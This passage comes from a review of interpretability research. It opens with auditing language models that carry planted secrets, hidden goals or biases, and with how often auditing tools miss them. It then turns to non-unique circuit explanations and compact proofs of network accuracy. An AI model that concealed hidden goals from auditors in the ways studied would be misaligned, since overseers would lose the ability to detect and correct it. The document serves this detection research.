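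The miss rate depends heavily on which types of model are tested. Averaged over all the tools in *AuditBench*, the agent missed 49 per cent of secrets in the easiest of the four types and 78 per cent in the hardest. The miss rate for ordinary models would lie between those figures if they were a mixture of these types, but they may resemble none of the four. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which types best represent future models.

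There is good evidence that some planted secrets are unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 planted models. They ran each one and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the planted model's activations made it write text that resembled its secret training data. For example, a model with false beliefs about baking produced recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent given this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

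Minder and colleagues think the planted models had overfitted to training data on a single subject. When they mixed in unrelated text, most of the trace disappeared, though sometimes the model also learned the planted behaviour less well. An ordinary model learns from a wide range of material, so a secret it picks up may leave no such trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether mixing unrelated data into the training data works as a general remedy. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They mixed in as much unrelated data as planted data. In eight comparisons using a language model that answers questions about activations, mixing made the behaviour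 substantially harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Mixing therefore does not reliably make planted models realistic.

The training method mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models to imitate the replies of models that already had a behaviour. The same technique identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in these imitators, against 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. Behaviours worked into the original training data were also among the hardest to find. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, although they tested this on only one behaviour. The large differences between methods are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and an error rate measured with one training method may be badly wrong for another.

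Planting a secret can damage a model in a way that hides the secret, so error rates from planted models are not always a lower limit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found this in *How to train your model organism*, when they retrained models on 80 of the *Pando* rules with a gentler method. The original models had reached 86 per cent of Gemma's score on a conversation test, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve more at revealing the rule when retraining had done more to improve the model's general knowledge and conversation.

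In 163 new models with planted medical biases, the relationship depended on the bias. Models biased by a patient's race showed more of the bias in their activations if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models biased by gender showed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. No single correction can therefore convert an error rate measured on models with planted secrets into one for ordinary models. Wang, Bau and Wallace also caution that their results are correlations, and the 163 models cover only three biases and one original model.

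These findings weaken a common defence of planted models. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed on a real hidden goal. This is persuasive if the planted rule is easier in every relevant way, but a tool may also fail because training damaged the model. When they repeated part of their experiment with general data mixed into the training, SAE features still gave no reliable benefit. Narrow training data therefore doesn't fully explain their negative result, but the result applies only to small models with simple rules.

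Planted models can also be used to compare tools, but a comparison on one type of model may not hold for another. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped the agent with one type of model made it worse on another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, and Sheshadri and colleagues give similar advice. A tool that did well on all of them would be a safer choice, even if nobody could say how often it would fail on an ordinary model.

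Researchers could test whether results from planted secrets carry over to ordinary models by using ordinary models whose faults they later confirm by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, and researchers eventually found the faulty training data. If auditors recorded their conclusions before anyone confirmed the cause, and kept the cases they got wrong, such cases would slowly form a test set of naturally occurring faults. The set would still leave out faults that nobody ever discovers, which may be the hardest to find.

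## Small networks with several explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can know the right answer in advance by planting a secret in a network, or they can study a network so small that a computer can check every possible explanation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach and found that the usual tests almost never narrowed the possibilities to one explanation. A typical network had many explanations that passed every test but differed on what the network was computing, or where.

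### Checking every explanation

The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It receives two inputs, each on or off, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is on. It has two layers of three units each between the inputs and the output. The network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or check whether the inputs match and reverse the answer.

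Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions that researchers commonly use. In the one that starts from the circuit, they ran every subset of the network's units and connections as if it were a complete network, and kept the subsets that made no mistakes. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each unit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of gate labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

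Starting from the algorithm, they listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tried to locate the intermediate results of two of them in the network. They tested each possible placement by swapping in activations from another input and comparing the network's output with the formula's result after the same swap. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas reached 100 per cent, in a total of 159 different placements.

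More data would have ruled out few of these explanations, because XOR has only four cases, apart from some random noise in the inputs, and every explanation had already passed the tests on all four.

### How one circuit gets 24 explanations

For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels, but 12 of these are the other 12 with the roles of two units swapped. The first unit's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when one is on, and highest when neither is. A logic gate has only two values, so labeling the unit as a gate requires a cutoff between two of these three levels. The unit means "not both" if the cutoff is below the middle level and "neither" if it is above. The second unit, in the same layer, has the same three levels. The explanation works only if one unit means "not both" and the other means "neither", but either unit can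 take either role.

Some of the remaining 12 explanations differ only in situations that never arise. In one, the output unit reverses the signal from one unit and ignores the other. In another, it also requires the other unit to be on. These two labels disagree only when both units are off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs. Treating such labels as the same leaves three explanations. The choice between them again depends on how someone splits a unit's three levels into on and off, and would be unnecessary if the description allowed three values per unit.

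Part of the ambiguity comes from describing the network only in terms of on and off. But this network has 58 other perfect circuits, and merging labels within one circuit doesn't help to choose between them.

### Larger networks and longer training

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations, though they might have had fewer if a small part of the network did all the computation and the rest stayed inactive. As the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one explanation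 in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the search from algorithms.

Changes to the training had mixed effects:

- Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A network with more to do probably has fewer spare parts.
- Training until the network's error was very small modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of places where each one fit.
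- Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had more possible labels, so the total number of explanations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations, so better training might reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

These results may not apply to language models, which are much larger but also have much more to do. Méloux and colleagues took a step in that direction with a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

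### What makes an explanation identifiable

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal account of what goes wrong. An interpretability task has three parts: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a class of explanations that would be acceptable, and a measure d of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. A question could be "What is the output if this unit is set to zero?" The expected error of an explanation e is

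L(e) = E[d(a(q), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ,

where a(q) is the network's actual answer to question q and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation implies. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest expected error. The definition can allow for harmless differences, such as two units exchanging names.

If even the lowest error in a class of explanations is high, the class contains no good explanation, and the researcher should look for a different kind. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the task isn't identifiable. In the XOR network, 85 circuits tie at zero error. Both problems can occur together, when several explanations tie at a high error.

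Whether a task is identifiable depends on the network, the questions and the class of candidate explanations. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, so a researcher can't make a task identifiable by asking fewer questions. Adding explanations to the class can only create more ties.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is that the class of explanations is so flexible that many of them can fit the same data, and the main remedy is to restrict the class. The other is that the network is redundant, with several causal pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the main remedy is to ask more searching questions.

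### Two heads that can each do the job

When a model has redundant parts, a finding can be stable and still unsupported. For example, a language model might have two attention heads, one in layer 3 and one in layer 9, that can each produce some behaviour without the other. If a search goes through the layers in order, removes everything except the head it is testing, and stops at the first head that reproduces the behaviour, it will return the layer 3 head every time, even though the layer 9 head would also pass the test.

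The researchers repeat the search on 100 resampled sets of prompts and get the same head every time. The overlap between any two results is therefore 1.00, far higher than in the circuit searches on GPT-2 small for the name task. If the 100 sets had been fresh rather than resampled, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the search returns this head at least 97 per cent of the time.

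If the search had started from the last layer, it would have returned the layer 9 head every time. The results support the claim that the layer 3 head is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it is the mechanism, since the search order determined which head was returned.

Removing the heads in every combination exposes the problem. The table compares what the network does with what three explanations predict.

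| Heads left in place | Behaviour occurs | "Layer 3 is the mechanism" | "Layer 9 is the mechanism" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 3 only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Layer 9 only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No | No |

If all four questions count equally, each single-head explanation has an expected error of 1/4, and "either is enough" has an error of zero. If the class included only single-head explanations, the two explanations would tie no matter how many prompts the researchers used. The researchers need both the extra questions and a wider class to find the right answer.

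Researchers can easily test two attention heads for redundancy if they already suspect them, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The redundancy may also appear only on some inputs, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### Redundancy in language models

The name circuit in GPT-2 small showed some redundancy, since backup heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternatives in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found one set of connections that performs the name task with everything else set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With either set, the model chooses the right name 100 per cent of the time.

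Chen and colleagues conclude that neither set should count as "the" mechanism, because each is one of many valid versions. They attribute this to how the model normally works, not to backups that act only after damage. One of their measurements makes that less certain. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. The second set can therefore do the task in isolation, but apparently not when the rest of the network is active. This is partly because the search favoured sets whose removal ruins performance. The result is strong evidence that the usual tests can't pick out one circuit, but weaker evidence that the model runs two separate mechanisms side by side.

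Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched a smaller space completely. The questions take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the country. In 28 of 32 cases, across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

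Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary, and one to eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there could be others elsewhere in the model that work as well.

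Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a different test can rule out an explanation. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. The effect carried over to new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. These results were consistent with the neurons carrying information about the capital. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal was related to a particular city.

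### Maps that fit an untrained network

Ties can also arise because the class of explanations is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in the swap test in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A step of an algorithm seldom corresponds to a few individual units, so researchers first use an alignment map φ to convert a layer's activations h into a new list of the same length. They replace some entries with those from another input, apply φ in reverse, and run the rest of the network. They train φ until the outputs match the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, but the theory behind the test doesn't require φ to be linear.

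Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
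- The network solves the task.

If the activations lose no information about the input, they determine exactly which input the network received. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the algorithm's answer after each swap and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. Because the map computes these answers itself, the match implies nothing about how the network normally reaches its own.

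The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used the name task and an algorithm that first works out whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. With a non-linear map, the match was perfect even in Pythia models with random weights. These models can't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this experimental result. In one respect the result is more worrying than the theorem, because the algorithm fitted networks that lack the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

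However, the maps had low accuracy on test prompts with names that hadn't appeared in their training. They had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general rule. Testing on new kinds of cases can therefore expose some false matches, as can comparison with a random network.

### How engineers handle doubt about the model

The layer 3 head and the flexible maps are examples of model-form uncertainty, or doubt about which kind of explanation is right. Resampling prompts can't reveal it, because every resample uses the same search over the same class of explanations. Other fields have developed ways to manage the same problem in their models.

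In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding an explicit term for what a model gets wrong. In simplified form,

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where y is a real measurement under conditions x, η is the computer model's prediction with settings θ, ε is measurement error, and δ is the discrepancy that would remain even with the best settings. If a model of a furnace predicts temperatures that are about 5 degrees too low at every point where engineers have a thermometer, δ will come out near 5 degrees. The uncertainty about δ then widens the intervals for new predictions, especially far from the measured conditions.

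US rules for large airliners accept structural analysis only for kinds of structure for which experience has shown it to be reliable, and otherwise require tests. The structure must also withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a test at about 1.45 times that load, and Airbus strengthened it. The factor of 1.5 leaves room for moderate errors in the analysis and for other uncertainties, such as variation in materials, but it isn't a probability. Tests like this one help engineers judge how large the errors in the analysis are.

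Both methods depend on measuring what the model predicts. Interpretability researchers can do this for outputs. If an explanation predicts how much an intervention will change a network's answer, they can measure the change and estimate the discrepancy. But the usual test of the two heads removes everything else, and both single-head explanations predict the outcome perfectly. The estimated discrepancy is zero for each, although they contradict each other about the mechanism. Multiplying by a margin like 1.5 doesn't help either, because "this head is the mechanism" isn't a quantity.

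The nearest equivalent to the aviation rule would be to trust a method only on the kinds of network where it has already found mechanisms that researchers planted. But those results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Engineers can measure a wing's breaking load by breaking the wing, but no comparable test shows what mechanism an ordinary network uses.

### Narrowing the class of explanations

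Researchers can respond by accepting only certain kinds of explanation. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a sensible test. Researchers can then measure the error of the best explanation of the allowed kind and calculate a confidence interval for that error.

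When explanations are restricted to linear maps, the interval describes only how well the best linear explanation fits. It doesn't account for the possibility that the true explanation is nonlinear, and there is strong evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, so even they may supply part of the answer themselves.

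Preferring the simplest explanation is another restriction, but it often leaves a tie. In the example of the two heads, both candidates are equally simple, so only an arbitrary rule such as "take the earlier one" can separate them. Méloux and colleagues also couldn't narrow the explanations of their networks to one by choosing the simplest, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Chen and colleagues found a set of three connections that performs the name task in GPT-2. When they excluded any one of the three, their search still found other sets that worked well.

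Developers can also restrict the network itself. Many different models perform almost equally well on the same data, and statisticians call these models a Rashomon set. An explanation of one may not hold for the others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that limits this set during training, so that the finished model is more interpretable. This could make explanations of new models easier to check, but it doesn't explain the models people already use.

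### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Some rival explanations differ only trivially. For the XOR circuit, counting mirror images as one explanation cut the list from 24 to 12, and ignoring differences that never arise cut it to three. Explanations can also differ in how much detail they describe the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a faithful interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a stated error of the circuit's. By this definition, a circuit has several interpretations at different levels of detail, the most detailed being the circuit itself. Researchers therefore have to agree on a level of detail before asking whether two explanations are equivalent.

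Researchers also need evidence in each case that different circuits are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits implement the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* found in its tests that circuits from different analysis settings couldn't replace one another. Researchers could get an error rate from this kind of test by drawing pairs of supposedly equivalent circuits at random and calculating the fraction that fail.

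The resulting claim covers a group of explanations, so it may no longer be specific about where the mechanism is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change the network. If the behaviour in the two-head example were dangerous, a developer who knew only that the two explanations were "equivalent" might delete the head in layer 3 and find that the behaviour continued.

### Reporting every explanation that fits

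*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when a task isn't identifiable, researchers should report the whole set of explanations that fit instead of one arbitrary member. They could also give each explanation a probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | data) ∝ P(data | e) × P(e),

where P(e) is the probability given to explanation e before seeing the data. If the two heads fit the data equally well, P(data | e) is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. Someone who starts out 70 per cent sure of layer 3 and 30 per cent sure of layer 9 will have the same probabilities after a million prompts. Such figures look like measurements, but the division between the two heads comes entirely from the starting assumption.

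If each of the 45,543 explanations from the circuit search on the XOR network is given equal probability, a set needs 43,266 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the right one. A set that large reflects the uncertainty accurately but is not very informative. It would be more useful to report the total probability of explanations that share a feature, such as using a particular unit. Even that total depends on how explanations are counted, because one with four wordings that never disagree in practice would get four times the weight of one with a single wording.

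Researchers can be more confident in claims that hold for every explanation in the set. In 9 of the 13 more confident cases that Yavuz studied, any two subsets that changed the model's preference shared at least one neuron, but the other four cases had no such overlap. This approach requires a complete set, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. The connections in GPT-2 small form 2^32,491 possible subsets. When Chen and colleagues collected 20 good solutions to the name task, the part common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more, so a part that appears in every result from a few searches may be missing from the next.

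### Judging explanations by their predictions

Researchers can also ask whether an explanation is useful instead of whether it is the true one. The expected error L(e) is an average over questions, so they can estimate it on new questions and give a confidence interval without knowing whether other explanations perform equally well. This approach makes far more findings quantifiable than any of the other responses.

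Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which the two sides judged explanations by different goals. Critics had warned that swapping part of a layer's activations can switch on pathways that are normally dormant, so the result may misrepresent how the network works. Defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network.

A usefulness score applies only to the questions used to measure it. If either of two heads can produce a behaviour, the explanation "the layer 3 head is the mechanism" predicts that behaviour perfectly while the layer 3 head is intact, but fails when someone removes that head and leaves the other. The explanation is therefore useful for forecasting ordinary behaviour but not for preventing it. Anyone who reports such a score has to state what the explanation is for.

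*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't rule out that a network really implements one particular algorithm, but points out that even someone who believes this needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. Méloux and colleagues compare equally good explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Physicists can safely use whichever is more convenient because they have a mathematical proof of when the two agree, whereas researchers who find two circuits for the same behaviour usually know only that both passed the same tests.

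## Proofs that turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound

Researchers usually test an explanation on a sample of inputs. For a few small networks, they have instead used an explanation to prove that the network is right on at least a stated share of all its possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a network on every input also proves how accurate it is, but usually takes far too long. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof without weakening the bound.

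### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences is 99.92 per cent.

In these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers, with attention rising about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect on the answer.

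Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network M of this design,

C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M over all sequences,

where C is a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number. Running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that C performs.

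### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues proved that they need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, the network is right on 17, 5, 42, 8 if it is right on every such sequence with the same largest and last numbers, including 17, 17, 42, 8 and 5, 5, 42, 8. Because order hardly matters, they can assume the worst order instead of checking each one. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power.

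To shorten the proof further, the researchers used the finding that attention rises steadily with a number's size. They treated all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumed that the head copies whichever of them would harm the output most. If the network might fail in that worst case, the proof counts all the sequences the case covers as wrong.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

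| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers treated as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention reduced to its main pattern and a cheap limit on the rest | 2 million | 31.6% |

Simplifying the attention saves little overall, because the work of checking what the head copies still grows with the square of the range of numbers. Among short proofs that reduce attention to a single pattern, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern. These proofs were equally long, so the difference probably reflects how well the explanation fits each network.

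The reduction in computation is much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

### Why small errors add up

A short proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't calculate, and those worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but a proof that bounds the two terms separately adds their lowest values, 0 and −10, and can guarantee only that the score is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of looseness by moving the average of one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent in the table would have been 34.9 per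 cent.

The same problem arises with the parts of the network that look like noise. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. After the researchers separated out the main patterns, the leftovers in one network could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless because the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next.

But to get 1.85, they had to multiply the leftover tables together, which a short proof is meant to avoid. When they instead multiplied together the largest amounts by which each table could stretch its input, the limit rose to about 43, enough to hide the difference between numbers six apart. A measure that took even less computation gave 2,732, more than the whole difference in score between 0 and 63. The leftovers don't reinforce one another nearly this much in practice, but the researchers had no short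 proof of this.

### What the bound guarantees

A bound of 95.3 per cent means that the network answers correctly on at least that share of the 16.8 million sequences. Unlike Asiaee's confidence intervals, the bound involves no sampling error, because the calculation covers every sequence. The guarantee is still incomplete, because the argument assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Gross and colleagues left a proof about the rounding to future work.

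Someone who only wants to know the average accuracy would usually learn more from a sample. For sequences of 20 numbers, the researchers' sampled estimate was 99.5 per cent, while the proof guaranteed at least 88.4 per cent. The proof is more useful when the inputs may not be drawn at random. It bounds the accuracy on separate groups of sequences, so a user can recalculate the guarantee for any other mix of the same sequences. An adversary could still choose sequences for which the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

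The guarantee is about the network's performance, and it holds even if the explanation is wrong. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explicitly require that the program never return more than the true accuracy, whatever explanation someone supplies. A bad explanation can therefore only make the bound too low.

A high bound also doesn't show that an explanation is the only or most natural one. A different description of the same network could lead to an equally short proof with an equally good bound. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proofs contain little about how the network works. Only the shortest ones required something like "the model pays more attention to larger numbers".

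### Comparing two explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by any other method. Wu and colleagues used them to study networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for how these networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed a third explanation that accounts for both sets of observations.

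They trained 100 networks and turned their own explanation and one of the earlier ones into proofs. The earlier explanation gave a lower bound of 0 per cent on accuracy for every network. The new one guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took, but gave a bound of 0 per cent for roughly half. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the new explanation in specific ways, so the proofs had revealed gaps in their understanding.

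Interventions had been less informative, since Wu and colleagues got results similar to those the earlier team had used to support its explanation, but on a network that the explanation could not fit. They also warn against reading too much into a bound of zero, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A low bound may therefore reflect a poor proof, but a high one is strong evidence that an explanation captures something real.

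### Larger and different networks

The networks that find the largest number have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a normal transformer that processes each token separately. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to an MLP with 512 units in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their network adds two numbers, wrapping around to 0 at 59 as a clock does at 12. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle.

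From this, Yip and colleagues proved that the approximation's relative error was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on which of the network's four main frequencies was involved. The actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so their errors partly cancel, but the team had no efficient way to calculate by how much. A bound of 1 or more would have been useless, so the explanation did help, but it left most of the network's precision unexplained.

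People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. A crosscoder resembles an SAE, but it uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of several layers. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

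where εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, Kₗ is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and tₗ is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer could triple a difference and added an error of 1, the limit would be 40 after four layers and 29,524 after ten.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same MLP unit, but the proof tracks only the strongest one. On average, that feature supplied 30 per cent of the features' total input to a unit. The researchers raised this to 60 per cent by training the crosscoder differently, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. They obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was still too loose to guarantee anything.

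### Verified circuits

Other researchers have proved that a circuit matches the full network on small regions of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan studied networks that classify images. They require that

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every image z within a small distance of the images in a chosen set. C(z) and G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the full network, and δ is the largest difference allowed. Each region contains infinitely many images, so sampling can't cover it. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the network into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the outputs from limits on the inputs. Their search removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

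They compared this search with an ordinary one that tested only sampled images. Circuit size is the average number of units for the digit task and the average number of filters for the other tasks. A filter detects a pattern anywhere in an image.

| Images | Ordinary circuit size | Ordinary circuits that met the requirement | Verified circuit size | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
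| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits met the requirement, as the method ensures, and they were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also addressed the choice of replacement activations, which had greatly changed the name circuit's scores. They required a circuit to stay within δ for every value the removed components could take on any image in a region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements met this requirement. The verified circuits always met it and were about the same size, but each took up to 90 minutes to find.

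These guarantees cover small changes to chosen images, not every possible digit or traffic sign. The guarantee from Anani and colleagues instead concerns whether a search would return the same circuit if its data changed. A verified circuit is also not necessarily unique. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, two circuits that share no components both reproduce the network's output on every input.

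### What limits these proofs

The main limit on verified circuits is the amount of computation they require. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and the networks they use come from standard benchmarks for verification software. Computation is a less convincing explanation for the limits of compact proofs, since the short proofs take little computation to run but guarantee too little.

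The larger barrier for those proofs is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Researchers can make up for missing understanding by calculating more, as Gross and colleagues did when they multiplied the tables together, but in a large model this soon takes too much computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not produce proofs that are both short and tight. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, which could give more realistic figures but not the same guarantee.

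Automation would make proofs easier to write. Researchers could even accept explanations from an AI system they didn't trust, because a sound program never overstates a network's accuracy. But the crosscoder work already offers a general recipe for the proof, and its bound for the whole model is still too loose to guarantee anything. A better proof writer, human or AI, could tighten the bound only by finding a reason the errors cancel or a way to calculate them with less computation.

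Even a tight proof needs a formal specification, meaning an exact rule for scoring outputs and a defined set of inputs. Tasks such as "output the largest number" and "predict the next word in this collection of text" have one, but "never deceive the user" doesn't. A developer could try to prove that a deception probe's score always stays below some threshold, but that guarantee would be only as reliable as the probe. The lack of a specification would therefore remain a barrier to proofs about the behaviours that matter most to a safety auditor, even if researchers could explain every error in the network.
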